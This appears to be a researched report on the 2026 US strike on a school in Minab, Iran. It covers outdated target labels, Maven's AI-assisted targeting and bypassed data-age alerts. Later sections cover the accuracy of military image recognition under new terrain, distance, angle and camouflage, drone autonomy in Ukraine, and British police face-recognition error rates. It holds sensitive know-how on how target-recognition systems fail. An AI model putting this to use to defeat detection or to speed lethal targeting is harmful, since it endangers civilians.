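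Each entry has an identification number and an agency responsible for keeping it current. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the process who thought the responsible agency was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) or the intelligence staff of Central Command, which ran the war. Each could have assumed the other was checking the entry.

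Central Command officers used the DIA's label to create coordinates for the strike, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. When such data is old, officers are supposed to check it against recent satellite images. Investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so. Accounts also differ on what the Americans thought the building was. The Los Angeles Times says the old classification was a naval facility, while one of the Post's sources said the building was listed as a factory.

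The military planned the campaign with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which supports decisions by combining satellite images, intelligence reports and other data on one screen. It runs partly on Claude, Anthropic's language model. According to the Washington Post, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. It is not publicly known whether the school was proposed by Maven or came from an older list. A former senior defence official told the Post it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list, since the United States had been planning for a war with Iran for decades.

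The software did give some warning. Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* said in July that senior commanders had bypassed alerts that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the alerts were built into the platform staff use to develop targets.

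These alerts were about the age of the data, and no public evidence suggests that any of them identified the target as a school. They may also have been very common. In Syria in the mid-2010s, American target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. If a large share of targets have such alerts, commanders who want to attack on schedule will be tempted to ignore them all.

### The dead and the unpublished inquiry

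The missiles hit the compound during the morning session. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes three strikes. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and called their parents, and the second hit that room. It is still unknown whether anyone on the American side looked at the result of the first strike before the others landed.

Death counts for the Minab strike differ, but by any of them it was one of the deadliest American mistakes in decades. Cohen cites Iranian state media as reporting 182 dead, made up of 168 children and 14 adults, while *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Keaten, 2026, Associated Press) cites them as reporting 168 dead in all. Iranian officials said more than 175, according to Stewart and Zengerle (2026) of Reuters. In March the chair of a UN fact-finding mission said more than 168, according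 to UN News (2026). The mission's September findings imply about 156, since they give at least 178 deaths for two strikes, apparently with 22 of them in the other one. Airwars, a research group that documents victims by name and age, has confirmed more than 100 schoolchildren among the dead.

Within a week, the first two stages of the military's usual damage assessment pointed to an American strike. Cohen's sources said commanders never ordered the third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official replied that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace it. The general submitted findings in April, and the official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and involved many layers. Cohen's sources also said Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews, which could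 have helped commanders still attacking Iran avoid the same mistake.

The Pentagon had not published the report by mid-October, when Senator Kirsten Gillibrand called for its release. Officials reportedly meant to hold it back until after the November elections (*Gillibrand urges release of Iran school strike report after reported delay*, 2026). Everything known about its findings therefore comes from officials who spoke to journalists, mostly anonymously, and some of these officials work for organisations that share the blame.

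### Human error, AI and speed

Officials told the New York Times in March that the error looked like an ordinary human one and was unlikely to have come from new technology. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites sources, including former military officials, who blamed the people who had spent years compiling target lists from satellite photographs. He argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information and an internet search would have turned up the school. The school had its own website, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

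An earlier mistake, made without AI, supports the first half of this claim. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the embassy for the headquarters of an arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin".

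The second half is weaker, because the military already had Claude and Maven in February 2026 and the school stayed on the list. A language model can find a school's website only if someone tells it to look, and Albergotti himself reports that analysts normally had a computer compare old and new images of a target only if a human reviewer had flagged it. Reviewers who had only the old information had little reason to flag the school.

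A different account came out in September. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, summarises a Bloomberg report in which officials familiar with the inquiry described a chain of failures that included outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. This account deserves more weight than the statements from March because the investigators had finished their interviews by September. But it leaves unclear how much each failure contributed.

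The two accounts are more compatible than the headlines suggest. The label was wrong long before Maven could have repeated it, and peacetime reviews had missed the error even without time pressure. But software helped set the pace at which people had to approve targets. Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, or about 460 a day. If an analyst needs an hour to check one target carefully, 100 analysts need ten hours to check 1,000. Software that cuts planning from days to minutes doesn't make those checks any faster unless it also does the checking.

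Just Security suggests another way AI could have contributed. If Maven took the old label from the database and displayed it with precise coordinates and a priority ranking, it may have given the label "a false aura of analytical confidence". Trusting the label for that reason would be automation bias, similar to the Apache attack of 1991, in which the commander mistook a typed-in position for a measured one. This is plausible, but no published evidence shows that a reviewer trusted the label because Maven displayed it.

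Commanders could also have ordered target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether they did. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the system, saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. But he also described targeting as a dying career, one he could barely find people for as early as 2017.

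### The cuts to civilian-protection staff

After a series of deadly strikes in Iraq and Afghanistan, Congress told the Pentagon in 2019 to reduce civilian casualties, and the Biden administration set up teams to do this. The teams helped commanders check that targets were military and drew up no-strike lists of places such as schools and religious sites. According to Michigan Public (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut these teams by 90%. *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026), an opinion piece in ScheerPost, reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found in May 2026 that the department had failed to implement its civilian-harm programme.

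The cuts came after Hegseth took office in 2025, so they cannot explain why the database was wrong in 2019 or why reviews before 2025 missed the error. They better explain why the last checks failed. A team compiling no-strike lists would look for a school like this one, which had a website and was less than 100 yards from a naval base at the top of the target list. Human Rights Watch's *US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026) says US forces had improved their targeting in recent years by using several sources of intelligence and teams that advised on the civilian surroundings.

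Still, nobody has shown that a full team would have reviewed this building in time. The inquiry could help settle that by recording how many targets the remaining staff examined before 28 February, and whether the school was on any no-strike list. A no-strike list kept in another unconnected database would have been no more useful than the 2019 note.

### The "active missile base"

Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, told a House committee on 19 May that the school stood on an "active IRGC cruise missile base" and that this made the investigation more complex than usual. The Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026) reports that he would not accept responsibility for the strike while the investigation continued.

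The Americans had good reason to attack the military buildings next door, but Cooper's statement does not explain why a missile hit the school. The school had its own walls and entrances, and the Post's sources said that it was on the target list in its own right. A missile that missed the base and hit the school by accident would be a different kind of failure. The active base next door made it easier to believe an old label marking the whole site as military.

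The UN-backed mission, made up of independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, was much harsher in September. Keaten reports that it found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, and that it called the school "clearly identifiable". It reached the same conclusion about a strike on a sports complex and residential area in the city of Lamerd the same day as the school strike. Central Command denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike.

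Just Security's earlier analysis considered a war-crimes prosecution unlikely to succeed, because nobody in the chain seemed to have known that the building was a school. It thought a charge of dereliction of duty more realistic. However, the analysis mainly addressed the crime of intentionally attacking civilian objects, whereas the mission accused the United States of indiscriminate attack. It also predates CNN's report about the ignored alerts. Those alerts make it harder to present the error as innocent, although they warned that the data was old, not that children might be in the building.

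Cooper also told the committee that his staff had examined 39 reported incidents at schools and healthcare facilities, and that only Minab "correlated" with an American strike. One mistake among the 5,500 targets hit by 11 March would be about 0.02%, well below the rough figure of 0.14% for American forces in 1991. If all 39 were American mistakes, the rate would be about 0.7%. The incident and target counts do not cover exactly the same dates, and both rates leave out every other kind of civilian building. Even the lower rate is not reassuring, because the strike at Minab killed over four times as many people as American friendly fire did in the whole 1991 war.

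### Why image recognition cannot correct a wrong label

Image-recognition software compares what a sensor detects with a description. If the description is "the two-storey building at these coordinates", a perfect system will find the building and a perfect missile will hit it, even if the building should not be on the target list. A label such as "IRGC facility" describes who uses a building and for what, and a barracks can become a school while the building still looks the same from above.

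Let *s* be the share of listed targets with a wrong label, and *e* the share of attacks that hit a different building from the one on the list. If the two errors are independent, and every hit on a different building counts as a mistake, then

wrong share = *s* + (1 − *s*)*e*

If 1% of the labels in a target database are wrong and 5% of attacks hit a building other than the intended one, just under 6% of engagements are wrong. Perfect recognition would remove the 5%, but 1% of engagements would still be wrong. In a list of 1,000 targets, those would be ten mislabelled buildings that the system recognised correctly and the missiles hit precisely. Tests of recognition accuracy would not reveal any of them if the testers took the right answers from the same database. Software trained on those answers could learn to classify a yard with a painted sports field as a naval facility.

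Analysts can also use image analysis to look for signs that the label is out of date. In Minab it could have detected new walls, public entrances and a play area. Suppose such a check catches nine out of ten wrong labels. If analysts run it on a random 100 of the 1,000 targets, it will catch about one of the ten on average. If they run it on all 1,000, it will catch nine. Running the check on more targets therefore matters more here than improving its accuracy by a few points.

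The check would also raise false alarms. If it flagged 5% of the 990 correct targets, analysts would do about 50 unnecessary reviews. These would take some time but, unlike a weapon's false alarms, would not kill anyone. The best argument for more AI after Minab therefore supports using it to recheck targets that people have already accepted.

### Changes since the strike

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), summarising another Bloomberg report, says Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the military's targeting system. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff also use more public information and follow stricter procedures for updating information on planned targets before an attack. Some defence officials and outside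 experts still worry that old data could cause another such strike.

Cooper sent his commanders a memo on 26 May reminding them to protect civilians in "every target nomination". Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* contrasts the memo with Hegseth's promise, two days after the school strike, that there would be "no stupid rules of engagement". A spokesman called it a general reminder. None of the reported changes restores the civilian-protection teams.

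An extra flag will help only if commanders act on it, and they reportedly bypassed the earlier ones to save time. Maven also still cannot correct the authoritative database by itself. That restriction is reasonable, because a program that could rewrite target records could also introduce errors into them. So when the software detects a school, a person still has to enter the correction, which nobody did in 2019.

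## How well machines recognise military objects

An attack by a weapon that searches for its own targets depends on image-recognition software to identify them, unlike the strike on the school at Minab. In published tests, such software often scores close to 100% on images like those it was trained on, but the score can drop below 40% on new terrain or at a new distance or viewing angle.

### How the software learns and how testers score it

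According to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of work on radar images, automatic target recognition covers both detection and classification. Modern software learns both from examples. People draw boxes around the vehicles in a large set of images and label them, and a training program adjusts a neural network until its boxes and labels match theirs. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at West Point, compares this to a small child learning to recognise cars. The institute says algorithms can work at a larger scale than people, but not necessarily more accurately.

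Labelling images is slow work. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about Project Maven, says that a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images. Manson told The Wire China that Maven first used military volunteers, who labelled images inconsistently and sometimes scrawled expletives on them.

Testers then run the software on images they held back from training. Recall is another name for the detection rate. Precision is the share of objects labelled as targets that are targets. If a weapon fired at everything it labelled as a target, its wrong-engagement share would be 100% minus the precision. Both depend on the base rate.

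Many papers report a combined score called mean average precision, or mAP. For each type of vehicle, the testers lower the threshold step by step, record the precision at each level of recall and take the average. They then average these figures over all types. A perfect system scores 100%, but a score of 60% does not mean that 60% of the identifications were right.

### Why the scores fall

Several recent papers measure how well machines recognise objects when conditions change. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026), Shaya trained a network on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle on sandstone and bare soil, then tested it on images from a factory site, a town and woodland. In *YOLOatr* (2025), Safdar, Akram and colleagues trained a detector on thermal video of four vehicles at distances of 1 to 2.5 kilometres and tested it at 3 kilometres. In *Domain shift-robust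 object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues trained a detector on photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles and tested it on camouflaged ones. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) reports one method's results on four sets of infrared images, one of which shows tiny ships seen from space.

| Test | Familiar conditions | New conditions | What changed |
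|---|---|---|---|
| Shaya | 96.8% correct | 22.8% correct | Terrain |
| Safdar and colleagues | 99.6% mAP | 37.7% mAP | Distance |
| Stein and colleagues | 86.6% mAP | 56.8% mAP | Camouflage |
| *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* | 0.608 overlap with the true target | 0.001 overlap | Ships seen from space |

The measures differ, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

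Shaya also tested how well a network could identify vehicles from the background alone. For more than 25 years, the main benchmark for this kind of radar software has been MSTAR, a set of images of ten military vehicles, on which networks now score about 99%. Shaya trained and tested a network on MSTAR images with the vehicle blacked out, leaving only a thin frame of ground. The network still identified the right vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The ground around each vehicle was the same in the training and test images, so a network could learn to recognise the ground instead of the vehicle.

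This shortcut lowers accuracy on new terrain. When Shaya hid the surroundings, accuracy in the new places rose from 22.8% to 30.8%. Accuracy was still very low, so the background explains only part of the loss.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the viewing angle. Shaya trained networks on radar images taken at certain angles above the horizon and tested them on images taken at other angles, always with the same amount of training data. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help.

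Uneven coverage in the training images is more worrying. When the images showed most vehicles from the test angle but a few only from 45 degrees away, the network's accuracy on those few was 9%, compared with 22% when the images showed none of the vehicles from the test angle. The network mostly mislabelled the poorly covered vehicles as well-covered ones. An army's image library will probably have similar gaps, for example for an ally's new truck, and the software may then mistake the truck for an enemy vehicle that the library shows from every side.

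In the thermal test, the new distance was only 500 metres beyond the furthest training distance. Overall precision fell to 51% and recall to 44%, so about half of the labels were wrong and the detector missed more than half of the vehicles. It did best on the T-72 tank, with 70% precision, while 72% of its pickup truck labels were wrong. The near-perfect score at familiar distances is probably too high, because frames from the same one-minute videos could appear in both the training and test images.

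The camouflage test was in some ways an easy one, because most of the photographs were close-ups from the ground in which the vehicle remained clearly visible, and the difficulty was telling similar types apart. The score still fell to 54% for vehicles covered with branches and leaves and to 60% for those under netting. Stein and colleagues then used an image-editing model to add artificial camouflage to copies of their training photographs. Altering a quarter of the training images in this way raised the score on real camouflage from 57% to 70%, with no loss on uncamouflaged vehicles. Drawing black bars across the photographs instead raised it to 63%. But the image editor did badly with multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised military covering, until the researchers had trained it on 14 examples. Designers can use this method to prepare for camouflage they know about, but an enemy has good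 reason to use kinds they don't.

Smaller changes also cause errors. In *Evaluating an Adaptive Multispectral Turret System for Autonomous Tracking* (2025), glints from hot water produced false positives in thermal images, and confidence scores dropped when targets moved fast or were partly hidden. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that repeated tuning can make such errors worse. If developers adjust a model until it works well in Europe, where they test it, it may get worse in tropical places, even though its training images covered them too.

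### Confidence and calibration

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described a US Air Force test of an experimental program for recognising missiles. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article in Defense One, the program's training data came from a sensor used to find a single missile at an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from a different sensor, used to find several missiles from almost straight above. The program was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. Because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, the test cannot show which mattered most, but Shaya's results suggest that the angle alone could have caused many of the errors.

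A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the objects it labels with 90% confidence, it should get 90% right.

Suppose a weapon labels 100 objects as missile launchers, each with 90% confidence, and may fire whenever its confidence is above 85%. It fires at all 100. About 10 of those targets are wrong if the weapon is calibrated, but 75 are wrong if it performs like the Air Force program. Raising the threshold helps only if wrong labels tend to get lower confidence than correct ones.

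Calibration can also fail when the images look the same as they did in training. Suppose half the vehicles on a test range are tanks, and the software gives a certain blurred shape 90% confidence because tanks produce it nine times as often as other vehicles do. On a road where one vehicle in 100 is a tank, the odds that any given vehicle is a tank are 1 to 99. Seeing the shape raises those odds to 9 to 99, or a chance of about 8%. The software will still report 90% unless someone adjusts it for the new base rate, which people may have to guess in a war.

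### Maven's record

The best-known military figures are for Maven, which began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone video. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These are Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Livingstone (2026) repeats in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*.

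These numbers are out of date, and they were always hard to interpret. The article gives no score for the analysts in bad weather, when they presumably did worse too. "Accuracy" could also mean either recall (the share of real objects found) or precision (the share of detections that are correct). The earliest reports on Maven show why the difference matters. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of about 80% a week after combat trials began. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of Manson's book, says that more than half of the early detections were wrong. These could both be true. If the software finds 80 of 100 real objects but also flags 100 rocks and bushes, its recall is 80% and 56% of its detections are wrong.

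Maven's results also depended heavily on location. According to *Point, click, destroy*, algorithms that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, Manson told The Wire China, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30% because the algorithms could not handle snow or tanks that had lost their turrets. The scores began to recover after the team collected new satellite images and had the algorithms retrained, but this took time that an army may not have in the first days of a war.

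Long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still made ten false detections for every square kilometre it assessed. People could discard these before passing on targets. A weapon using the same software to search 20 square kilometres on its own would make about 200 false detections.

Other evidence favours machines. Just before one American drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. Maven, tested later on the same video, detected him in less than one second. A member of the Maven team told Manson that an algorithm would never have fired the shot in a friendly-fire case he had witnessed in 2011, and that "the machine can't be worse than a human". The 60% and 84% figures contradict that as a general claim, but the shepherd case supports the narrower claim that software that watches for people can warn a crew faster than an analyst can. A false warning usually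 causes only a delay.

### The drone war in Ukraine

In Ukraine, this kind of software has had to work against jamming, camouflage and decoys. It is most often used for terminal guidance. A person picks the target on a video screen, and the software steers the drone over the last stretch, so the drone can still hit the target if jamming cuts the radio link.

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS report based on interviews with officials and manufacturers, says autonomous navigation of this kind raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. One or two drones could often do a job that had taken eight or nine.

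These are hit rates, meaning the share of drones that reached the chosen target. They are approximate, since CSIS says that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius". *Ukranian Drones*, a repost of a press report, describes a semi-autonomous Bumblebee drone that hit the outside wall of a Russian position after human-piloted drones had missed. It was unclear whether the explosion harmed anyone inside.

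An identification rate would be the share of chosen targets that were enemy targets. Terminal guidance does not improve it. If operators pick the wrong object on 5 of 100 flights, a 15% hit rate means that on average fewer than one of those five drones hits it. At a 75% hit rate, almost four do. Operators still pick the wrong object on 5% of flights, but each mistake is five times as likely to end in a hit.

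Automatic target selection is harder, because the software has to find and label the target itself. CSIS reports that the range at which it can do this has grown from 300 metres to about 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions, and that the software counters camouflage and decoys. But Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captured "less than half of the targets" because they were camouflaged, and that it worked better in big offensives against vehicles in the open. His estimate is not a test result, but it seems more believable than CSIS's claim, because he sells drones and has little reason to understate what they can do. CSIS also lists camouflaged targets among the unsolved problems.

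Every Ukrainian drone maker that Livingstone interviewed, including Matviyuk's company, leaves the final decision to strike to a person. Matviyuk's reason was to protect civilians. The danger to them comes from false positives. A tank that the software misses harms no civilian, so a low capture rate would not by itself justify leaving the decision to a person. The companies gave no figures for false positives, but lowering the threshold to catch more tanks under netting also produces more false positives.

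The reliance on human operators may be changing. In March 2025 CSIS found no full autonomy on the battlefield, and only 10,000 of the drones Ukraine bought in 2024 were AI-enhanced, compared with the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. In September 2026 the Ukrainian news agency УНН still reported, in *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку*, that AI could not fully replace the operator. A month later, Kuzakov and Martyshchenko of Radio Svoboda published an article on Ukrainian forces with the translated headline "Found it, hit it. Now without an operator".

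Russia may already have used a drone that chose its own target. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found a small Nvidia computer and unencrypted recognition software in the drone's wreckage. The software is good evidence that the drone could classify objects, but it does not by itself prove that the drone chose its target without a person, or show what the drone classified the target as.

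### Unpublished results and the pace of improvement

Outsiders cannot tell how accurate the best military systems are now. Kraus notes that Maven's budget is classified and that the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. The published accounts include no current accuracy figure for Maven and no false-positive rates for Ukrainian or Russian drones in combat.

General image recognition has improved quickly, so the old figures probably understate what is possible. In the ImageNet contest, where programs had five guesses at the main object in a photograph, the best program's error rate fell from 28% in 2010 to about 2% in 2017. Developers also need fewer images of their own, because they can start from networks already trained on huge general collections. Stein and colleagues reached 86.6% mAP on uncamouflaged vehicles with only 24 training photographs of each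 type. If that holds for other tasks, retraining after a surprise could be much faster than it was for Maven in Ukraine.

Better general models can still fail in new conditions. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a model trained on about 180,000 radar images. It matched the ordinary network on MSTAR and was 6 points better at naming vehicles that Shaya had blacked out, but it got only 16.8% right on new terrain. Some problems have little to do with the model. Manson says that some vessels running recognition software have a single camera, and a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt the tracking.

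## Face-recognition error rates in laboratories and on the street

British police publish the false alerts from their face-recognition cameras, while armed forces do not publish the errors of their recognition software. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) counted 10 false alerts in a year among more than 3 million faces. This rate, measured on real streets, is far below the error rates in the published tests on vehicles. But the Met chooses where to put the cameras, which photographs to search for and where to set the alert threshold, and all three choices affect this rate.

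### From a face to a match

The software first finds a face in an image and straightens it so that the eyes are in a standard position. A neural network then turns the face into a vector, a list of often several hundred numbers. Developers train the network on many photographs of each person until photographs of the same person give similar vectors and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones. Two photographs of the same person never give exactly the same vector, and those of two different people can give very close ones, so the Welsh news site Wales247 goes too far in calling the vector a "unique mathematical representation" of the face.

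A common way to compare two vectors, *a* and *b*, is the cosine of the angle between them:

*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the vectors. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0. Manufacturers use their own scales, so a threshold of 0.6 in one product and 55 in another may be equally strict.

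Bad light, a turned head or an old photograph lowers the score of a true match, and some pairs of strangers score high because they look alike. The two ranges of scores usually overlap, so raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more true ones. The same tradeoff applies to the threshold in an autonomous weapon.

A passport gate does one-to-one checking, since it compares a traveller with a single photograph. A street camera compares each face with a whole watchlist. If two different people have a chance *f* of scoring above the threshold, and the list holds *N* photographs, the chance that an unlisted passer-by sets off a false alert is

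1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ

This is roughly *Nf* as long as the result is small. A crowd of *M* unlisted people therefore sets off about *MNf* false alerts.

One-to-one tests often set *f* at one in a million, which is strict enough for a passport gate. With a list of 10,000 and a crowd of 38,000, the same setting would produce about 380 false alerts in a day, so a street camera needs a much lower *f*.

The formula wrongly assumes that everyone is equally easy to confuse with someone else. In a British test, photographs of one volunteer scored above 0.6 against five different people in a police database, and the testers could not find out why. Someone like that could repeatedly set off false alerts.

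### Good and poor photographs

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known laboratory tests. Its easiest searches use mugshots, which police take from the front in good light. Neurotechnology, a company that entered the tests, reports results for a database of 12 million on its page *FRVT 1:N Identification*. The most accurate algorithm missed 0.12% of the people in the database and returned a false match in 0.3% of searches for people who were not in it, or about one false match per 4 billion comparisons. The French supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it ranked first in all the mugshot categories of NIST's latest results.

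NIST also tests algorithms on webcam pictures, profile views and photographs from airport kiosks. Algorithms outside the top group make more errors even at a border, where people usually face the camera. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that an algorithm ranked 112th of more than 350 missed 1.1% of true matches between border photographs, at a false-match rate of one in a million.

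In at least 5% of the images in NIST (2019), the quality was so poor that the right person, though often still top of the list, had a score that could equally have belonged to a stranger. Only a person looking at the pictures could then decide whether they matched. Algorithms have improved since, so the share is probably smaller now, but police can't choose the quality of a shop's security video, and their own photographs can also be bad. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that a "sizeable portion" of the custody photographs Scottish police took between 2019 and 2024 are unusable for face recognition.

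### The test on Oxford Street

Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested live face recognition during five real police operations in July and August 2022, four in central London and one in Cardiff. About 400 volunteers, mostly from agencies that supply film extras, mixed with the crowds and walked past the cameras about ten times each (Mansfield 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*). The laboratory later replayed the video against a watchlist of about 178,000 custody photographs. It included the volunteers' photographs to measure the detection rate and left them out to measure the false-positive rate.

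The software was NeoFace, from the Japanese company NEC. Given good still photographs of the volunteers, it ranked the right person first every time. On the street, at the default threshold of 0.6, it recognised them on 89% of their walks. When they were not on the list, it matched them to a stranger on 0.3% of their walks.

A watchlist of 178,000 photographs is much larger than police normally use. If it were scaled down to 10,000, the false-positive rate would be about 1 in 6,000 people, and at 1,000 it would be about 1 in 60,000. The table applies the same rate to the smallest and largest crowds in the test.

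| Photographs on the watchlist | False alerts in a crowd of 7,000 | False alerts in a crowd of 38,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| 178,000 | 21 | 114 |

The National Physical Laboratory has since tested a second product on the same video. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) shows how much the threshold matters.

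| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate, list of 180,000 | Expected rate, list of 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | none seen | below 1 in 20,000 |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 reduces false alerts by a factor of 24 and lowers the detection rate by only 7 percentage points. This is a good trade-off for the police, who may get another chance to find a wanted person the camera misses, but a ship's crew has no second chance to detect a cruise missile.

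Detection also depended on the surroundings. NeoFace recognised 91% of volunteers when the street was fairly quiet and 85% when it was crowded. On the busiest day it recognised only 77% of those under 170 centimetres tall, probably because other people hid them. In Cardiff, the cameras failed in 33-degree heat and the police hurriedly set up a replacement. Detection was significantly worse until the laboratory changed the software's settings for the replay. Police could not have done this for people who had already walked past.

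In other ways the test was easy. The days were all sunny, and the volunteers were told not to look down at their phones. The photographs on the list were at most a day or two old, whereas a wanted person's custody photograph may be years old.

### What police forces have counted

The Met's latest detailed figures cover September 2024 to September 2025. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports 10 false alerts among more than 3 million faces, and Jacques's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (2025) reports 2,077 alerts in total from 203 deployments. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, gives the results of a British Transport Police pilot at busy stations. The Sussex figures come from Biometric Update's *London police says facial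 recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. The Manchester row adds up six deployments between 12 December 2025 and 9 January 2026 from Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026).

| Force | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | over 3,000,000 | 2,077 | 10 | 1 in 300,000 | 0.5% |
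| British Transport Police | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 330,000 | 100% |
| Sussex | 180,000 | 61 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Greater Manchester | 116,308 | 55 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The Met and the British Transport Police had almost the same false-alert rate per face. But the Met's cameras recognised about 2,000 people on its watchlists, while the British Transport Police's cameras at stations recognised nobody and produced one alert, which was false. One alert is weak evidence about later ones, but as with Patriot in 2003, a tiny error rate can produce a high share of wrong alerts.

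The zeros are uncertain because the samples are small and the police decide which alerts count as false. With no false alerts among 61, the true share could still be as high as about 5%. The Manchester register lists three of the 55 alerts as true but "unconfirmed". If those three were misidentified, the share would be 5% instead of zero.

A force cannot count the people on its watchlist whom its cameras miss, but the laboratory's test suggests that the cameras miss about one in ten, or more at a strict threshold.

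South Wales Police has used live face recognition since 2017. According to the Caerphilly Observer, the force sent officers to the wrong person hundreds of times in the first few years because of false alerts, but has not done so in the past five years. These figures exclude false alerts that an operator dismissed. They also come without the total numbers of faces scanned and alerts, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate per face or per alert. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* reports 93 arrests from more than 150 deployments, which suggests that true matches were also fairly rare.

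The early London trials caused a dispute because one side measured false alerts as a share of faces scanned, while the other measured correct matches as a share of all matches. Mansfield cites a detection rate of 72% and one false alert per 1,000 faces for 2016 to 2019. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex, who observed six of the trials, reported in 2019 that they could verify only 8 of 42 matches as correct, or 19%. Some of the other 34 may also have been correct, since officers did not stop everyone. Both sets of figures can be true. If 10,000 people walk past and five of them are on the list, the rates Mansfield cites give ten false alerts and between three and four true ones, so nearly three quarters of the alerts are false.

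### The settings behind the low rates

Police tell critics that these problems are in the past. After the Met won a court case over the technology in 2026, its commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, said the system had scanned more than 3 million faces in the previous year and produced just 12 false alerts. The force quotes him in *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. The South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* puts the number of faces scanned in 2025 at over 3.5 million, which would make the false-alert rate about 1 in 290,000.

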